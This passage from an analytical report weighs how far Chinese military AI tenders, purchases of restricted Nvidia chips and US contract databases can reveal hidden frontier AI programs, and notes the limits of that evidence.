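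Many scientists who were never charged were also afraid. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, but even a smaller effect would be damaging. It would also make the data less reliable, because a scientist who drops a Chinese co-author, gives up a research topic or leaves the country out of fear produces the same gaps and moves that software might treat as signs of secret work.

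Errors in entity resolution make this worse, because they mostly affect people with common Chinese names. A merged record that gives a DeepSeek engineer a career at an American hospital is just odd, but the same kind of error could give an American professor a job at a Chinese military institute, which is close to what the China Initiative accused people of hiding.

Analysts can reduce the danger by publishing totals instead of names, as Schons and colleagues did when they estimated the number of researchers at each company. A monitoring system could report that an institute had gained twelve specialists in large-scale training within a year, and name them only if other evidence justified a closer look. The software would still need individual records to calculate the total, so somebody would have to control access to them.

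Totals also do less to hide people's identities when the numbers are small. If an institute has only three specialists in a field, a colleague could easily work out who they are. Statistical agencies often suppress counts that low for this reason, but a monitoring system that did the same would miss a secret team while it was still small.

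## What do Chinese military tenders show about AI systems?

Tenders describe purchases by institutions, so analysts can study them without tracking individuals. The PLA has published thousands of notices about AI, which are probably the most detailed public evidence of what it wants from the technology. Its units are trying out AI in nearly every part of their work, mostly through small contracts. None of the requests or contracts that CSET describes is for training a frontier model.

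### How the PLA buys

The PLA has two main procurement websites. The older one opened in October 2005 to help military buyers and suppliers find each other, according to *Military opens material procurement website* (Ma, 2005). It covers goods, construction and services. The second, for weapons and other military equipment, opened in January 2015. According to *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (Defense Mirror, 2015), it carries equipment needs, procurement notices, policies and lists of companies.

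Chinese law requires civilian agencies to announce their purchases promptly, except for business secrets, according to the translation in CECC's *Government Procurement Law (Chinese and English Text)*. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issues separate rules for military buying. Some of these are fairly open. For example, suppliers can complain about how a unit bought goods or services, and the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, reports that the rulings appear on the procurement site. The rules for equipment are harder to learn about. Very few details emerged when new ones took effect in November 2021, according to Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations*.

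One purchase can produce several notices. A unit may first disclose that it intends to buy something, then invite bids or ask companies for quotations. CSET classifies all three as requests for proposal. After choosing a supplier, the unit may publish a winning-bid announcement, which names up to three bidders. If it considers only one supplier, it may publish a sole-source announcement instead. CSET classifies both as award notices.

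A public tender notice may leave out important details. In instructions from January 2025, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology told bidders to obtain a digital certificate and get the tender documents through the military's procurement site. In a July 2025 software request, the university described a teaching platform and a data-collection system at length, but it would give some of the coding standards only to the winner, under a confidentiality agreement.

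Other notices are classified. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's first large study of these records, collected 66,207 of them from April to November 2020. About a quarter had a secrecy label of "confidential" or "secret", but the share varied greatly with the kind of notice:

| Kind of notice | Records | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of a requirement | 5,620 | 52% |
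| Invitation to bid | 10,691 | 30% |
| Inquiry | 12,931 | 5% |
| Award after bidding | 17,239 | 13% |
| Award to a sole supplier | 3,847 | 8% |

The PLA and its defense companies classified about half of their statements of need, but only about one in eight of the awards that followed bidding. These shares cover only purchases that left a record in the collection, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many purchases left no record.

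### Why would an army publish its wants?

The first reason for publishing tenders was to reduce corruption. Lewis (2005), in *PLA Procurement Website*, quotes an officer of China's paramilitary police who hoped that the new site would reduce "behind-door" deals. Lewis compares this with the United States, where openness about military purchases is mainly a form of oversight and does little to reassure other countries. An army that publishes tenders for this reason is trying to control its own buyers, and the benefit to foreign analysts is unintended.

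Competition later became another aim. When the equipment site opened, the PLA said it wanted to break down barriers in procurement. In August 2016 it published more than 800 equipment research projects, worth 3.7 billion yuan (about $557 million), on the site. According to People's Daily Online's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016), this was the first such release and was meant to encourage competition in a formerly closed sector.

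Probasco and colleagues give a similar explanation for the AI requests. China's state-owned defense companies have struggled to develop the technology the PLA wants, so the PLA is looking for suppliers outside the traditional defense industry. A company that makes speech-recognition software for call centers, for example, may have no contacts in the army and wouldn't hear about the work unless it was advertised. This would explain why the PLA's requests are so specific, even on sensitive subjects such as tracking satellites. CSET inferred this motive from the documents, but it fits what the PLA said about its equipment site.

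According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well on a public contract may later get invitation-only or sole-source work that the PLA does not publish, which gives companies a reason to take part. If a trial succeeds, the larger orders may not be published, and if it fails, there may be no more orders, so an analyst may see only one small contract in either case.

### CSET's first count

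Fedasiuk and colleagues started with 18,354 public equipment contracts from 2020, which covered everything from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the contract names for 14 broad keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The keyword "learning", for instance, had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the total. About a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and the next largest group was for intelligence and surveillance.

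The study is best known for its estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The calculation multiplies the AI share of contracts by the PLA's approximate equipment budget:

1.9% × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues regard $1.6 billion as a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. But 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value. If AI contracts are smaller than average, their share of spending is lower, and the 205 that stated a value averaged only $240,000. The PLA's service branches also awarded only about a fifth of the public contracts in the sample, while state-owned defense companies and research institutes awarded most of the rest. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than $1.6 billion.

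### Who wins the contracts?

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that state a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is close to the 2020 average.

The number of notices rose by 20 percent between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, but their total value rose by only 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Neither figure is a very reliable measure of growth, because a few large contracts can probably change the totals a lot. Notices from January to April of the two years make up only a fifth of the collection but more than a third of its total value.

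Among the 1,560 organizations that won contracts, 338 won at least two. CSET sorted these repeat winners into three groups:

| Repeat winners | Organizations | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

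The PLA seems to have found many new suppliers without giving them most of the money. Nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners report no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned companies received about 63 percent of the money that went to repeat winners. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation alone won 90 contracts.

"No reported state ownership" is also a looser category than "private company". The top winner in this category, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group that included iFlytek executives took it over. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden, also in this category, was founded by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and received large investments from two regional governments. Its sale of a complete combat drone to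 the PLA's missile force is still notable, because the PLA has traditionally bought whole weapons systems only from state-owned companies.

Bidding records offer some support for the idea that newcomers can compete. Companies that reported no state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. However, the notices name no more than three bidders, and CSET calculated these rates only for organizations that had won at least twice, so companies that bid and never won are left out.

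Some winners are universities with no prominent military links. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organization that rates Chinese universities by their defense ties, had classed the university as low risk. Foreign universities can usefully check tenders to learn whether a research partner also works for the PLA, though this is a different task from finding a secret laboratory.

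### What does the PLA ask for?

Award notices contain little detail about how a product should work, so Probasco and colleagues studied the requests instead. They reviewed by hand a large share of the more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations. They left most of the requests about robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies.

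Many requests are for decision support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander might do. One unit wanted a system to sort world events by time, place and circumstances and predict how they would develop. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. For targeting, the PLA mostly sought help finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few requests were for damage assessment after a strike.

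Maritime uses recur throughout the tenders. The PLA wants software that combines data from several kinds of sensor to follow ships, and software that recognizes submarines by their sound. Temperature and salinity affect how sound travels through water, so sonar operators need to know the conditions around them. Several tenders are for maps or predictions of these conditions, or for measurements of the ocean's background noise. CSET connects this work with American submarines, which China finds difficult to detect and which could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan.

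Some requests concern deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One unit asked for a system to collect material in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wants to detect deepfakes and asked one supplier for four detection models and three sets of test data.

In cyber operations, one request was for a platform to search for intruders on a network, lure them to decoy systems and trace where they came from. Another was for software to test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, which the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages. That is possible, but a general test of encryption software might well include older methods anyway.

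Much of the list is more mundane. For one security system, the PLA wanted over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other units wanted to forecast fog at sea, detect early signs of an epidemic or find out whether people were gambling on their phones.

Some requests are hard to classify because their wording is ambiguous. The Chinese phrase 目标检测 can mean detecting a military target, but it is also the usual computer-science term for finding objects in an image. In requests about satellites, "algorithm" may refer to AI or to the standard equations for calculating an orbit. Probasco and colleagues generally included doubtful cases, and they assumed that ocean research had a military or security purpose because the PLA was paying for it. These choices are reasonable for a survey of the PLA's interests, but they make its interest in AI look somewhat broader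 than the documents can prove.

Most of the budgets are small, and many requests set a deadline of only three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that the PLA is building prototypes and wants to learn quickly what works.

### Requests for DeepSeek

Probasco and colleagues also found requests to install language models from DeepSeek. Their collection ends in December 2024, so some PLA units wanted the company's models before R1 made it famous in January 2025. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that DeepSeek appears repeatedly in PLA procurement documents. According to the summary in Jamestown's *Technology Archives*, Cheung, who also studied the PLA's research papers, concluded in October 2025 from procurement documents that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek.

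In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also reported that the PLA was using such models in cyber training and had explored them for writing software on isolated internal networks. They listed medical uses as well, including drafting patient records.

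These records are good evidence of adoption, but they do not show that DeepSeek works for the PLA. Anyone can download its main models, so a contractor could install one on a military network without telling the company. Many tenders require bidders to have operated for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues cite the requests for DeepSeek's models as a sign that this rule has exceptions, because DeepSeek was founded in 2023. They overlook the possibility that an older company could have bid to install the model.

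The House committees had more direct evidence of contact between the PLA and a different developer, Zhipu. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. What they discussed is unknown, so they could have been buying an existing product or arranging something that would count as a hidden AI program.

Running a model also takes far less equipment than training one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 processors over about two months, but a single server with eight recent processors can run it. A request for a server that can run DeepSeek is therefore almost no evidence of whether the buyer could develop a rival model.

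### What is missing from the tenders?

CSET's two recent collections contain no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. The PLA presumably buys missiles and warships, and the AI inside them, through other channels. This gap matters more for detecting a hidden program than for studying AI adoption, since a secret program is the kind of project officials would classify.

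It is also unclear how many of the requests led to a purchase. CSET found more than 9,000 requests and 2,857 award notices for the same two years, but dividing awards by requests doesn't give a success rate. One project can produce several requests, a unit can buy something without publishing the award, and neither study reports having matched requests to awards.

Even an award notice shows only that the PLA chose a supplier. The system might arrive late, not work, or work well but never be used by soldiers. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well any of the systems performed. A later contract to maintain or expand the same system would be better evidence of use than the award, because an army has little reason to maintain software it has abandoned.

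The small size of these contracts is another reason to think they don't fund frontier development. DeepSeek estimated that processor time for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. That is about the value of 22 average PLA contracts for AI, and the largest American training runs cost far more. A secret project could divide its spending among many small orders, but it would still need a great many processors. Nothing in CSET's account of these contracts points to such a project.

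### How seriously should one take the list?

According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, believe the PLA is experimenting with whatever technology is available and expects small gains to add up. On this view, cheap contracts with short deadlines are a strength. An army that tests a hundred ideas and drops ninety may learn faster than one that spends years on a single large program.

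The same contracts could also come from many units buying similar things with little coordination. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requirements for base security systems were strikingly alike. The units may have copied a sensible standard or paid for the same work several times. The political scientist Yoram Evron, whom McFaul and colleagues cite, argues that China's efforts to open defense procurement to civilian companies have had only limited success. If Evron is right, a long list of new suppliers may make the change look larger than it is.

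The CSET analysts caution that a drone that works in development may not work on a battlefield where the enemy is trying to stop it, as the war in Ukraine has shown. They add that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks some of the data it would need to train military AI, such as recordings of foreign radar signals. Some of the requests may be attempts to fill these gaps, so a long list of requests for sensor data could be a sign of weakness as much as of progress.

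Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that the PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but doubts that the promise will hold. CSET similarly worries that Chinese leaders, who distrust their own officers' judgment, may use decision-support software to compensate. The tenders are compatible with both the promise and the doubts. They show that the PLA wants software to advise its commanders, but how often a commander may overrule the software depends on orders and training, which the PLA does not put out to tender.

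The tension between what China says and what its military seeks to buy is clearer in space. China's government says that it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space", while PLA units have asked for algorithms to detect and track satellites, in some cases apparently for targeting. Satellite operators need much of the same information to avoid collisions, and these requests are shorter and vaguer than most. But the requests are still a reason to doubt the official statement, especially since China has already shown that it can destroy a satellite in orbit.

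## What do Chinese tenders show about restricted chips?

Some PLA tenders are for hardware instead of software, and hundreds of these specify AI processors, including chips that the United States tries to keep from the Chinese military. Universities that work with the PLA advertise for the same chips. Suppliers have often accepted the orders, but the records seldom show whether the chips arrived. Nearly all the orders are for far too few chips to train a frontier model.

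### The export rules

US law can block a sale because of what the chip can do or because of who is buying it. The rules based on what a chip can do date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export the most powerful AI processors to China and normally refused to grant one. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these processors, made slower versions for the Chinese market, but the department restricted those as well a year later.

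| Nvidia processor | Rule for ordinary Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | License required since October 2022 and normally refused |
| A800, H800 (slower versions for China) | On open sale until the October 2023 rules, then treated like the A100 and H100 |
| H20 (a later version for China) | License required since April 2025 |
| H200 | License normally refused until January 2026, now considered case by case |
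| RTX 5090 (a graphics card) | License required for the standard version, but not for special versions made for China |

The January 2026 change followed President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in return for a share of the revenue. The conditions include independent testing and safeguards against remote use by prohibited parties, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026).

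The rules about buyers rely on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations that need a license to receive controlled US technology. A listed organization may need a license even for equipment that other Chinese customers can buy freely. The new route for the H200 doesn't help these buyers. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has been on the list since 2001, and the department still reviews license applications for it with a presumption of denial.

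The rules have also had gaps. In May 2025 the department stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that covered sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the department did not clarify until May 31, 2026, that those sales still needed a license. The new rule on overseas data centers took effect on November 19. It also requires a license for most exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An analyst therefore has to check the date of a tender before treating it as a sign of a violation.

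Buying a restricted chip was not illegal in China, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, so an army unit could advertise openly for A100s. Buyers may become less open, because Beijing wants them to use Chinese processors and has told customs officers to stop H200s at the border.

### From 97 chips to 540 records

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, the first careful count, was published in 2022, before that year's rules. It examined about 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies issued in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. Probably none of the chips needed an export license at the time, and none of the seven suppliers was on a US restriction list.

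CSET concluded that targeting individual suppliers would be like playing "whack-a-mole", since the PLA could always find another. It recommended controls based on a chip's technical characteristics, and the October 2022 rules took roughly that form.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, did the largest search so far. It examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, a period that includes years before and after the change. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that over 540 of the records name a specific processor model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes the result as more than 500 attempts by PLA units to get Nvidia chips, which the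 units identified by name or technical specification.

Not all of the 540 records show attempts to get around US law. The four models account for 322 mentions, so at least 218 records must list something else, which may or may not be a restricted chip. Some of the A100 records also date from before October 2022, while the chip was still on open sale in China. WireScreen's announcement doesn't divide the A100 count by date, but the Times confirms that requests for restricted models continued after the controls.

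WireScreen has a commercial reason to make procurement data look revealing, but its analysis also includes evidence that the controls partly work. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a PLA research institute on the Entity List, had more trouble getting chips after 2022. The New York Times reports that some of the institute's tenders failed and it had to reissue them in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and using new kinds of suppliers.

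Tenders also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a low budget or too few bidders. The argument would be stronger if WireScreen had compared failure rates before and after October 2022, or between tenders for Nvidia chips and tenders for Chinese ones. The timing still makes the controls a likely cause, particularly because the institute reissued its requests instead of dropping them.

WireScreen identified 374 companies in the trade, from large listed distributors to firms with one employee. One company switched from food trading to processors on the day it changed its name. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia processors inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the order looked like a domestic purchase.

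The chips can also be hard to find when they are a small part of a larger order. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing that awarded a 2.56 million yuan construction contract in late 2022, which included four Nvidia workstations. Software that classifies tenders by title alone would probably label this one as building work.

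Even an order that names AI processors may have little to do with AI. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by guessing them. Costello suggests that the unit may also have wanted to train an AI system for hacking. That is possible, but hashcat needs no AI, and A100s suit it because graphics processors can make many guesses at once.

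### What universities bought and rented

Universities publish their purchases too, and some of them do military research. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters story, describes six contracts at Northwestern Polytechnical, which works on military aircraft and missiles:

| Contract in 2026 | Nvidia chips | Stated purpose or user |
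|---|---|---|
| Purchase, October | 2 H200s | Management school |
| Two rentals, January | 8 H200s each | Adapting and training AI models |
| Rental | 8 A100s | Not stated |
| Rental | 8 A800s | Not stated |
| Rental, April | At least 24 A100s | Simulations of structures and fluid flow |

The prices make the rentals look genuine. One of the January contracts cost 441,700 yuan for eight H200s over seven months, or about 11 yuan per chip per hour. Another Chinese university's supplier listed the slower H800 at 10 yuan an hour. Buying eight H200s at the price the management school paid would have cost 3.5 million yuan, about eight times the cost of the rental. A buyer who needs the chips only temporarily therefore has a good reason to rent, even when secrecy is no concern.

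The records do not show where the suppliers got the processors. An A100 may have entered China legally before October 2022 and changed hands since. The H200 reached the market only after the controls began, so an H200 at a blacklisted university would be much stronger evidence that somebody had broken US rules. But EconoTimes notes that the award for the two H200s does not show where they came from or confirm that they were delivered.

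Reuters examined 26 records in all and found similar orders elsewhere. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, and Beihang University, which does aerospace and defense research, bought four A800s. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counts at least 56 restricted chips in university and institute purchases between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, worth about $1.7 million. Many were part of large mixed orders. C4ADS treats such totals as an undercount because they include only chips that a document explicitly mentions.

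An order from Jinan shows how easily a search of tenders could miss restricted chips. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center there, which is on the Entity List, announced the winner of a contract worth 148,500 yuan (about $22,000). Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the product list included "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", an Nvidia desktop AI computer. The brand column gave the reseller's brand, "Yixin", so software searching that column for Nvidia would have missed the order.

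The notice lists the quantity only as "one batch", which at that price can hardly have been more than a handful of devices. It also does not specify whether the graphics cards were the standard RTX 5090 or a version for China. That would normally determine whether a Chinese customer could buy them without a license, but it matters less here because Radio Free Asia found that US rules barred the center from buying either product.

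### Request, award, delivery and use

A tender for chips, like one for an AI system, can end at the request or the award, with no delivery or use. News headlines often describe chips as "bought" or "acquired" on the basis of an award alone.

WireScreen's announcement does this in its title. According to The New York Times, the underlying records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips to the PLA but do not document final delivery. The Wire China, a magazine founded by WireScreen's co-founder, gives the same caution. Costello nevertheless told the Times that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

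Procurement records alone don't prove that the restricted chips were delivered, but it is reasonable to believe that some were. Chinese public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfill an order before they announce the winner, as Baptista notes. Suppliers would also struggle to win repeated awards if they never delivered. The records don't show how many chips arrived, or which ones.

A second source sometimes helps in judging whether a supplier delivered the chips. In 2022 the company Sitonholy won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. No record shows whether it delivered them, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization, which makes a delivery more believable.

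C4ADS used customs and trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipment records are better evidence than a tender that chips reached China, but worse evidence that a military unit has them, because customs and trade data often don't show who received the chips.

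The clearest evidence of use comes from scientists themselves. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* relays a Reuters review that found a paper in which researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions used four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images. A professor in Beijing also advertised that his laboratory owned eight. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* found blacklisted institutions whose websites mentioned older Nvidia chips already in use.

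Bloomberg's June 2026 review found that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school was seeking to rent H200s, but did not establish whether the school had succeeded. In November, Reuters reported the two January awards to rent H200 servers for that school, probably the result of the same search. That report moved the case from a request to an award, but neither account confirms that anyone at the school has used the servers.

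PLA requests are weaker evidence than any of these. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they say their data cannot show how much of that hardware the PLA uses.

| Source | Buyers | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick | PLA units | Requests |
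| CSET (2020 records) | PLA units and defense companies | Awards |
| WireScreen | Mostly PLA units and military institutes | Requests and some awards |
| Baptista | Universities and research institutes | Awards for purchases and rentals |
| Radio Free Asia | A supercomputing center | One award |
| C4ADS (trade data) | Often unknown | Shipments into China |
| NDTV | Universities and a state-backed laboratory | Use, from a published paper |

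### How many chips is that?

Nvidia's reply to the WireScreen analysis was about scale. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and that the PLA's requests fell far short of this. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts fall short too. If each rental covers one server, except the April contract for 24 chips, the total is:

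2 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 24 = 58 chips

The 58 chips are 0.058 percent of 100,000. The university may never have had all 58 at once, because the seven-month rentals awarded in January had probably ended by October, when it ordered the other two H200s.

Rizzo's threshold suits Nvidia, which wants to sell to China. But the university's 58 chips are less than 3 percent even of the 2,048 used to train DeepSeek's V3, which was close to the frontier in late 2024.

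Two military contracts in WireScreen's analysis are much larger. In one, the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, awarded 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or individual computers. The announcement does not give the number or make of the processors. If each node had eight, the cluster would have 3,792 processors, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

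The price, about 835,000 yuan a node, is consistent with that possibility. Wuhan University of Technology recently paid 86,000 yuan for each of four A100s, so eight would cost about 690,000 yuan at that rate. But the defense university is also known for building conventional supercomputers, which simulate weather and weapons and may have few AI processors or none. An analyst looking for a serious training effort should give this cluster's specifications much higher priority than the two chips at a management school.

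The other is a 20 million yuan agreement between the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force and Paratera, a company that rents out computing. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the money would buy two million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million for V3's final training run. Here too, the figure is only an upper limit for any one job, because many users could share the agreement for unrelated work. But because an army can rent computing, the number of chips it buys is a poor measure of how much it can use.

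Civilian projects are larger still. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. The projects in these documents rely on restricted Nvidia chips and are together worth more than 23 billion yuan, or over $3 billion. That total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only planned. One site in Gansu province was due to install thousands of chips by the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived.

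Even if developers spent the entire 23 billion yuan on H200s at the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid, they would get only about 53,000. A large buyer would pay less per chip, but the total covers many separate projects owned by local governments, companies and universities. It is therefore better evidence of continuing demand for Nvidia's products than of any single program.

Public records miss most of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. That is about 70,000 in half a year, and the 56 chips that C4ADS found in half a year of university contracts are fewer than one in a thousand of that number. The comparison is rough because the years and buyers differ and private companies need not publish tenders. But it gives little reason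 to expect a search of tenders to find a large private cluster.

### Why a few chips can still matter

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but many military uses take far fewer. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that a server with eight processors is enough to adapt one of China's leading downloadable models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

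A rough calculation supports Deng. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each word fragment in the data. Suppose a unit adapts a model with 32 billion parameters using 100,000 military records of 1,000 fragments each:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If eight of them each run at 40 percent of that speed, the job takes about 100 minutes. V3's final training run would have taken roughly 40 years on eight chips.

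Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three PLA server requests, each for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes. The original H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 768, enough to hold the model and leave some memory for running it. Eight is the number an engineer would choose to run a finished model.

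Simulation doesn't always need many chips either. McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with help from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Such work could improve a missile or help an aircraft avoid detection. Rizzo's comparison with a network of 100,000 chips is a good argument against the claim that these orders reveal a frontier program, but it doesn't show that they are useless to the PLA.

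Nvidia also argues that China has millions more domestic chips than its military needs, so the PLA has no reason to depend on American ones. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, disagreed in its annual report of November 18, 2026. It found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips for AI-enabled weapons while Chinese processors still lagged behind (AsiaOne, 2026, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*). The commission called China's shortage of computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to export controls (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*).

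Both could be partly right. China may have enough processors for its army and still too few to match American companies. A PLA engineer may also prefer Nvidia's chips because they are faster and the software is familiar. The tenders fit this explanation, since some require domestic technology and others specify Nvidia.

However, if Nvidia is right about the supply of domestic chips, small orders for its products are only weak evidence against a hidden AI program. Zhipu reportedly already trains models on Huawei processors. A secret state project could do the same, and a search for restricted chips would not find it.

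## What do public records show about programs in other countries and in companies?

The United States publishes more about its military purchases than China does, and Russia publishes much less than it did before 2022. Nobody is publicly known to have found a secret frontier program in American or Russian records. The best recent evidence of undisclosed frontier work is about two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and came from people familiar with their internal debates.

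### What American contract databases disclose

US federal agencies must report most contract actions worth $10,000 or more, and anyone with an account can search the records on SAM.gov, the government's contracting site, according to its help page *Contract Award Data*. A typical record gives the supplier, the buying office, the amount and a brief description. A second site, USAspending.gov, also lists subcontracts of $30,000 or more. According to its guide, *About the Data* (2025), some descriptions are just administrative codes or contain no meaningful information.

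Military awards stay hidden for 90 days to minimize risk to military operations, according to the Pentagon's reporting guidance, *PGI 204.6 -CONTRACT REPORTING*. That delay hardly matters to someone looking for a program that will take years. The exemptions matter much more, because agencies do not report a contract if the required data would be classified or if reporting it would compromise national security, according to federal rules reproduced by FindLaw.

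Some unclassified deals are also easy to miss. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that are exempt from some of the usual procurement rules. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin 2026), testimony for Congress's audit office, identified $77.5 billion of these agreements from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 that the Pentagon had reported to SAM.gov but not to USAspending.gov. Subcontract data is also incomplete. The auditors estimated that about 70 percent of awards in two small-business research programs involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of the awards they reviewed had any subcontract data. They also found a record that wrongly showed a grant recipient passing on $1 quintillion to another organization.

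Intelligence budgets are almost entirely secret. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a total of $81.9 billion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives another $50.0 billion. Neither breaks down its total. One percent of the combined sum is about $1.3 billion, more than 200 times the cost DeepSeek reported for processor time in V3's final training run. An intelligence agency could therefore pay for a serious training effort without visibly changing the published totals, though it would still need a place to house the chips.

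### Tech Inquiry's count of indirect sales

Large technology companies often sell to the government through resellers, so a search for the company as supplier misses many of its sales. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, looked for these sales in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020). He searched the descriptions of federal awards from January 2016 to June 2020 for company and product names, then reviewed the matches by hand. The search covered selected military, intelligence, law enforcement and diplomatic agencies.

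| Company | Awards through other firms | Some of the intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,860 | Dell, CDW |
| Amazon | 477 | Four Points Technology, ECS Federal |
| Google | 384 | Daston, DLT Solutions |
| Facebook | 172 | Sage Communications |
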